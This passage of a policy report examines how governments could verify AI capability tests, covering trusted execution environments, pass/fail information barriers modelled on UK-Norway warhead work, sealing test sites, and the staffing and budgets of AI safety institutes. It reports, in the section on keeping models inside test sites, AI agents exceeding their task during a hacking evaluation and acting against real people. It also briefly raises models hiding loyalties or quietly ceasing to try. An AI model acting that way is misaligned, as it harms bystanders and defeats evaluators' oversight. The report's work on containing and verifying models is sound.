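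The pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, tested it with questions that no model had ever seen, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's institute ran a separate test, using its own secret prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

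A foreign government's institute has tested a closed American model without showing the company its questions or receiving the weights. Trask and colleagues published no scores, but they showed that the procedure worked with a commercial model. They reported that it slowed computing by less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing did.

A rival state would want several more guarantees. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the reviewers couldn't check all of it against the agreed list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every piece of the software exactly to confirm its hash. Google owned the model, the machines it ran on, and the service that signed and checked the proof of what had run. Singapore could reasonably accept that arrangement, but Beijing would see it as an American company vouching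 for itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model from 2025. The strongest models need many chips at once, and early TEEs covered only one AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer Nvidia systems can also encrypt the links between chips, so size is becoming less of an obstacle. Hacking tests may be harder to run this way. In the pilots, testers only had to send questions and collect answers. A realistic intrusion test needs tools, target machines and days of work by an agent, all of which would have to run inside the TEE or connect to it safely.

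### Whether the hardware would survive a state attacker

Two long studies have examined which methods could verify an AI agreement between governments that distrust each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that within one to four years, a TEE could prove that the tested model was the same as the trained or deployed one. They considered the problem solved in principle. The 2026 pilot fits that estimate for companies that cooperate.

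*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic about the hardware, and expects a determined state to get around the methods built into chips until they improve a great deal. It judges that only methods relying on people could be used with little preparation: protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These could support a secret test, since an engineer who had helped swap the model might tell someone.

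The study gives several reasons. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers, and in 2024 people found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies. Chip companies seldom invite the best outside experts to attack their products. Customers also pay for speed, and making chips faster often makes them less secure. Between rival states, one side may distrust both the factory that made the chip and the building where it runs. Software updates usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself, and by the study's calculation, replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

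In 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open a machine and attach a device to its memory can extract secrets from current trusted execution environments (TEEs). A proper repair would need redesigned processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for one as unrealistic. A cloud company can guard against intruders with locks and cameras, but in a declaration between states the most likely attacker is the state that owns the building.

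The machine's location therefore determines which secret is at risk. If it is in Country A, Country A's engineers could try to read Country B's questions or forge the proof. If it is in Country B, Heron's weights are at risk. Putting it in a third country that both trust would help, provided neither can access the hardware there.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of chip, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. An American and a Chinese make would be the obvious pair, and Huawei is among the companies working on such features. Repeating the test makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. If each make independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the other side can exploit, the chance that both do, which forgery would require, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A flaw in either make is enough for a leak, and the chance of at least one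 is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The repeat run is therefore best kept for tasks whose exposure both sides could accept.

Both studies have as a fallback a small computing centre that the two countries secure together, which relies more on guards than on chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the testing side supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that nobody has rigged them. The host controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, limiting what goes out by cable and searching people as they leave. The host would also want the storage drives to stay behind, because they would have held its model. Nobody has built such a centre for this purpose, but it requires much less new technology than a chip that can resist attack by a state.

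Inspectors working there could also retrain the model and change their tests as they learned more, which a sealed program with a fixed list of questions can't easily do. But human inspectors would remember what they saw, so both studies raise the possibility of using an AI inspector that would report only its conclusion, after which its operators could wipe its memory. AI agents are now capable enough to make this worth trying. The two governments would still have to agree on whose model to use, and each would suspect the other's model of having hidden loyalties.

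### Reporting only a pass or a fail

Countries that want to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads face a similar conflict. Inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds weapons material, but the owner can't let them study the contents. Britain and Norway began work in 2007 on a device called an information barrier, which takes a sensitive measurement and shows only whether the object passed.

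The device is a radiation detector connected to a box of electronics. Plutonium gives off a pattern of gamma rays that depends on its mixture of isotopes, and weapons-grade plutonium contains a high share of plutonium-239. The box calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and compares it with an agreed threshold. The exact ratio, which may be secret, never leaves the box.

Each country built a prototype from the same agreed design (Hoibraten, 2011). In an early exercise, the box showed a green light for fissile material and a red light otherwise. The exercise used radioactive cobalt as a substitute for fissile material. The team measured plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples.

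Even so, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) called the device a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Each side has to be sure that the device does only what they agreed. The warhead's owner worries that it might record the secret measurement, and the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged it to pass everything. The team wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code much closer to what the processor executes, to find out which was easier to check. Software for testing an AI model is far larger, so it would be even harder to check.

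The surroundings also caused trouble in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, where Norwegians played the inspectors. Security rules stopped their hosts from describing the building or the container in detail, so the inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts might fool the detector. They left without a workable plan for inspections. A year later, Britain and Norway met delegates from 13 other countries. One topic was how anyone could know that an object entering the process was a real warhead. Testers would have the same doubt about whether a system presented as Heron was really Heron.

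For Countries A and B, the equivalent of a green light would be a statement of whether Heron had solved half of the intrusion tasks. This would hide the exact score, which a proud or nervous government might prefer. The developer would also learn very little about the questions. But three things could go wrong.

Repeated tests could reveal the score anyway. If Country B could change the threshold each time, it could first ask whether Heron had solved at least 50 of the 100 tasks, then at least 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would be enough to find the exact number. The agreement would have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests.

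A pass or fail also hides uncertainty. If Heron's true success rate on such tasks is 47%, it would still solve 50 or more of a fresh set of 100 about 31% of the time by luck. Allowing a third result, "too close to tell", would be more honest and would prompt a longer test.

The most serious loss from reporting only a pass or fail is the transcripts, which allied testers read to find broken tasks and grading errors. Keeping the weights safe doesn't require withholding them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. The full transcripts of 200 tasks, at a million characters each, come to about 1.6 billion bits, so they could leak at most 0.02% of the weights, although a rival might learn something useful from the model's answers. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the tester could receive its own questions and the model's answers while the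 developer received only the score. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers themselves.

### Keeping the model inside the test site

A test site also has to protect the outside world from the model. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a hacking evaluation and acted against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

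The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, though some security work remained. Other organisations had similar incidents this year, so the problem is not unique to Britain.

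The pause lasted at least four weeks. If a declaration had been due in September and Britain's institute had been the only approved tester, other governments would have had to wait or accept a result without the most important hacking tests. Using several sites would reduce that risk, but each would need the same safeguards and would hold another copy of the secret tasks.

Isolation can also lower the score, because a model that can't look up a manual or download a tool may fail a break-in that it would manage with internet access. Testers can restore some realism by copying useful documents and software onto the closed network beforehand. They should still report the restriction, since a state that wanted a low score could cut off the internet and truthfully call it a safety measure.

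### What each arrangement needs

| Remedy | Self-testing | Joint testing | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and secret tasks | Shared tasks give outsiders something to rerun | Each side brings its own secret tasks | The body writes and guards the secret tasks |
| Commitments | Essential, because outsiders don't see the test | Useful for stopping late changes by either side | Useful for proving that every state got the same treatment |
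| TEE or jointly secured centre | Needed to prove to outsiders which weights ran | Needed to protect both sides' secrets | Needed to protect weights from the body's staff, and tasks from the developer |
| Pass or fail only | A choice about what to publish | Mainly for biological and nuclear tests | For reports to other states, while the body keeps the logs |

Secrecy is easiest when a state tests its own systems, because a home institute with cleared staff can keep both the test questions and the model weights within one country. The difficulty is persuading other countries to trust the results. Publishing commitments takes almost no effort, and CAISSI or a Chinese laboratory could start now without a treaty.

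A joint team needs the most protection because each side brings secrets into a room with its rival. Using published tasks avoids this problem in tests of hacking, but not of biology. For biology, the safest combination would be a jointly secured centre and a pass or fail result, but the testers would still have to trust questions that only one side had written.

A neutral body could keep its own secret tasks from every government, but it would probably never receive the best national ones, because governments are unlikely to share tests based on their own intelligence with international staff. For nuclear weapons there is also a legal limit, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries build a bomb. This is why the British could never simply have shown the Norwegians a warhead. Giving the body a detailed nuclear weapons test and its answer key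 could raise the same objection if it employed people from countries without such weapons. The body might have to leave that subject to the nuclear powers and accept a sealed result from them.

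## Staff, money and speed

Keeping test questions and model weights secret adds to testers' work. Governments employ few people with the right skills, and the country with the strongest models spends surprisingly little on such staff.

### What the institutes have

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, therefore estimates CAISI's working budget at about $15 million a year.

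UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million per financial year, which is about $89 million at the exchange rate implied in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Published comparisons with CAISI's budget differ because of the loan. The Associated Press story on ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer, which counts the loan, puts it at almost six times.

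Transformer also reported in July that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, its American counterpart, which suggests that CAISSI has a few dozen people. The difference may already affect results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI, though CAISSI may have reported its findings privately.

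CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST, the standards agency that contains the centre, has also served as its acting director. The White House's plan to move three senior officials to its own staff would remove a noticeable share of the experience at an organisation this small.

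The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the centre's budget to $27 million and give the wider programme 34 new AI positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A separate bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. In November the Associated Press still gave the budget as $10 million.

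Britain's institute is richer but has also been disrupted. In July the new government of Andy Burnham decided to break up the department that houses it. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. In October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, several times what CAISSI gets from Congress.

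The founding figures for the other institutes are only a rough guide to their size and may well be out of date. The EU planned about 140 staff for its AI Office in 2024, but many of them write rules or promote AI instead of testing it. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Singapore placed its institute in a university research centre that had started with S$50 million in 2022. South Korea planned for around 30 staff, and Japan built its institute inside an existing government agency, with help from several ministries. Most of these bodies could contribute a few good testers to a joint exercise, but probably couldn't test every leading model on their own.

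### More testers than duties to be tested

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that have no leading AI developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. It lists 136 provisions on evaluating AI, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require developers to test their models.

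Another 23 provisions created institutes, toolkits or testing programmes without requiring anyone to submit to a test. The study concludes that these states are building the capacity to evaluate AI systems faster than they are making evaluation mandatory. In its 2026 strategy, for example, Canada promises a larger institute but places no new obligation on developers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

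Schwab and colleagues say the main gap outside the EU is in authority more than capability. They are right about authority, but counting legal provisions can't show whether an institute has enough staff. If South Korea passed a law that opened every model sold there to testing, its institute would still need people to do the tests.

For declarations, it makes some sense that these states have trained staff before securing access to closed models, because training a team takes years and a treaty could grant access in one sentence. If the United States and China ever accepted a neutral body, Canada or Singapore could offer it staff who had practised on open-weight models and whose countries had no leading developer to protect. But those testers' skills would fade if they had no access to the strongest closed models in the meantime.

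### Who is hard to hire

The people who build models are usually the best at getting high scores out of them. They know which tools help, how to divide a long task, and when a little extra training would reveal an ability that prompting doesn't. IFP points out that testers have to experiment to find the most effective set-up, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. A junior engineer who can run a benchmark may still not notice that the model stopped trying to solve the task.

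Testing for dangerous abilities also takes experts in those dangers. Someone with experience breaking into company networks professionally can tell whether a simulated network is realistic. In biology, the most informative test is often a human uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without the model. Such a study requires biologists, volunteers, safety reviews and sometimes a laboratory. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two of their 136 provisions. IFP expects American testers to borrow weapons specialists from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. This is sensible, but the testers would have to wait for people who already have full-time jobs.

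Classified tests narrow the choice of staff further, because an American security clearance can take months and normally requires citizenship, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies. Very few people have a clearance and expertise in both elicitation and weapons science. Managers therefore build teams from people who each have one or two of these qualifications, which is partly why a serious test needs so many people.

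Joint teams between rivals would be harder to staff, because no tester is likely to hold security clearances from both the United States and China. Each side would have to keep its cleared specialists away from the other's staff, or limit the joint work to tasks that need no clearance.

Government pay makes these problems worse, because AI companies offer more. IFP's cost model assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, which is near the top of the ordinary federal scale, or about $350,000 with overheads. Leading AI companies have advertised base salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for experienced research engineers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House hearing in July that the testers the government needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty".

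Governments can attract staff with things other than pay, such as access to classified information and the chance to see several companies' models instead of one. UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the gap in pay doesn't rule out good hires. In China, testers at Shanghai AI Laboratory can presumably get help from the engineers who build its models.

### Testers who used to work for the companies

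A government that wants skilled testers will mostly hire them from the companies being tested. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, led OpenAI's governance team. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, as CAISSI's head of AI safety.

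A background like this is useful evidence that the tester understands the models, but it can also bias a result through friendships, unsold shares or the hope of a job later. Tours of duty would make the hope of a job a stronger influence, because a tester on a two-year contract has to think about the next employer from the start. A biased tester could accept the company's explanation for a strange failure without investigating further, even if they never falsified a score.

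A tester's former employer can also count against them politically. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Collin Burns, who was briefly director of CAISI, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If governments choose testers according to which companies they favour, foreign readers have one more reason to doubt the results.

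Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would help. Testers could sell their shares, report any job talks, and stay away from a former employer's models for a year or two. But a small team would find the last rule hard to follow. Suppose an institute has 20 testers, six of them recently from OpenAI, and needs 15 for each test. The rule would leave it only 14 people to test an OpenAI model.

Companies can also influence a government without hiring anyone. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, not to test the companies' models, and accepting the credits is not improper. But the same government runs UK AISI, and a quarrel with either company could put that company's credits at risk. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry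 and charities could fund fellowships and partnerships at agencies such as CAISI. A cautious version of the bill would not let that money fund anyone who scores models.

Conflict rules would do little to reassure a rival state, which mainly distrusts the tester's government.

### How many testers would it take?

If 15 people spend three weeks testing each model, each test takes 45 staff-weeks. If a state's companies release 20 models a year that need testing, the institute would need 20 × 45 = 900 staff-weeks a year. A full-time employee works about 45 weeks a year after holidays and training, so the institute would need 900 / 45 = 20 testers.

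British figures suggest that 45 staff-weeks is on the low side. In its annual report, Britain's science department (DSIT, 2026) counted more than 30 advanced models tested and more than 100 technical staff, but didn't say how long the tests took. A hundred people provide about 4,500 staff-weeks a year. If they tested all 30 models in one year, they had at most 150 staff-weeks for each. At 12 models a year, a more likely pace for an institute founded in 2023, they had up to 375 for each.

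Much of that time is spent on research, so these are upper limits. If a third of it is spent testing models, which is only a guess, the range falls to 50–125 staff-weeks per model. The table includes a case with 100 staff-weeks.

| Case, for 20 models a year | Staff-weeks | Full-time testers | Yearly cost at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, three weeks per model | 900 | 20 | $7 million |
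| One team, with a second repeating a quarter of the work | 1,125 | 25 | $8.8 million |
| One team, six weeks per model | 1,800 | 40 | $14 million |
| Two states each run the full three-week test | 1,800 | 40 | $14 million |
| One team, 100 staff-weeks per model | 2,000 | 44 | $15.6 million |
| Two states each run a six-week test | 3,600 | 80 | $28 million |

CAISSI could just about afford the cheapest case if it did nothing else. It would have trouble affording the others, although even the most expensive costs less than a third of UK AISI's yearly budget. Partial repetition adds a quarter more work, which seems worthwhile because it lets a second state check whether the first team's scores hold up on randomly chosen tasks.

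These totals leave out the people who build the tests. In its model for a fully equipped centre, IFP budgets $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. If that ratio held here, 20 testers would need about 36 builders. IFP hopes that a finished test can run for many years without a major update. This seems optimistic for declarations, because tasks leak, models become too capable for them, and any task that one state opens for another to inspect is used up.

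Joint testing can save money at this stage even though it duplicates the runs. Two states would need a total of 72 builders if each built a full set of tests, but only 36 if they shared one set. The saving shrinks if each state insists on its own secret tasks, as rivals would.

### When several models arrive at once

An average of 20 testers also depends on companies spacing out their releases, which they don't. On 22 September Anthropic launched one new model and OpenAI launched two. An institute testing all three at once, for three weeks each, would have needed 45 people. With one team of 15, it would have finished the last model after nine weeks, well past the 30 days that American agencies get under the executive order.

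If 20 models a year arrived at random and each test took three weeks, an average of 20 × 3 / 52 ≈ 1.15 models would be in testing at any moment. Under a Poisson distribution, more than one model would need testing about 32% of the time, more than two about 11%, and more than three about 3%. An institute with two full teams, or 30 people, would keep up most of the time. Real releases cluster because companies respond to each other, so tests would overlap more often than this.

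A home institute is most likely to cope with a busy month, because it can borrow people from other agencies or ask the company to wait. A joint team needs staff from two countries to be free at the same time, along with visas and approved equipment. Allied institutes could divide the models between them and each check a sample of the others' work. Rival states would find that harder to accept, because each would want its own people present when the other's strongest model is tested.

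The speed of testing also determines how long a declaration stays useful. If Tarassenko's rate of three generations a year is right, a leading model stays current for about 17 weeks. A three-week test takes 18% of that time, and a six-week test 35%. A neutral body that took 16 weeks, as the chemical weapons inspectors did with the grenades from Mariivka, would report on Heron about a week before its successor came out. States could reduce the delay by starting tests before release and publishing a provisional score before the full analysis.

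### What automation can and can't do

AI agents can already take over much of the routine work. They can set up test machines, run attempts overnight, search logs for crashes and draft new tasks for a specialist to correct. The Network's guidance on automated tests covers the simplest part of this work.

Using AI to select transcripts for human review could save many hours of staff time. Heron's 100 tasks, with ten attempts each, produce 1,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 167 hours to read them all, or more than four working weeks. If an AI picks out the 150 most doubtful ones, a person can read those in 25 hours. Someone should also read a random sample of the other 850, because AI judges in the allied exercises disagreed with human graders on about a quarter of the agents' tasks.

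The saving on a whole test is smaller. Suppose 60% of the 45 staff-weeks goes on work that software can help with, and automation removes four-fifths of that work. The test then needs 45 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 23 staff-weeks. Automating all of that 60% would still leave 18 staff-weeks. Testing the same number of models with about half the staff would be a large gain for a body as small as CAISSI, and testers could also use the time saved to try harder to raise the score.

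Experts would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous ability, whether a task resembles a real attack, and when further testing is no longer worthwhile. An AI agent can help with the last decision by trying hundreds of prompts and tools, and it may soon be better at this than most people. But governments would then have to agree on whose agent to use, as they would with an AI inspector. Two states could each run their own agent on the same logs and have people resolve the differences, but this would add back some of the work that automation had saved.

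### Staffing a neutral body

States will pay for a large international staff when they want one, as they do at the nuclear and chemical agencies. The IAEA has roughly 2,500 employees and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, though it spends much of that on work other than inspections. The OPCW has about 500 employees and a budget of roughly €80 million. The most expensive case in the table, with 80 testers, would cost around a third of the OPCW's budget, so money is a small obstacle for the governments that would be paying.

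Recruitment is a bigger problem. Both agencies must try to hire from many countries, which makes their staff more acceptable to members, but the skill needed to test AI systems is concentrated in a few American and Chinese cities. International civil servants also earn much less than engineers at AI companies. A neutral body could borrow an arrangement from the IAEA, whose member states lend it experts and pay for them. That would bring in good people quickly, but mostly from the countries with the most at stake, so the body would need to bar lent staff from scoring models from their own countries.

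A neutral body can't require its staff to hold American security clearance without excluding Chinese nationals, or Chinese clearance without excluding Americans. The OPCW has its staff sign secrecy agreements instead. These may be enough to protect a company's trade secrets, but probably not tests based on national intelligence.

The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and the IAEA normally does the same. The limit keeps permanent officials from filling an office and gives more nationalities a turn, but the agencies also lose experienced staff, and the OPCW has sometimes made exceptions. With 80 testers, a seven-year limit would mean replacing at least 11 every year.

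In AI, few people would stay that long anyway. If the average tester left after two years, the body would have to replace 40 a year, and half of any team would have less than about a year's experience. A longer contract with a bonus for finishing it, followed by a paid year in which the tester may not join an AI company, would slow turnover and reduce the conflict of interest. The paid year would also put off some of the best candidates, because a year away from the leading models is a long time in this field.
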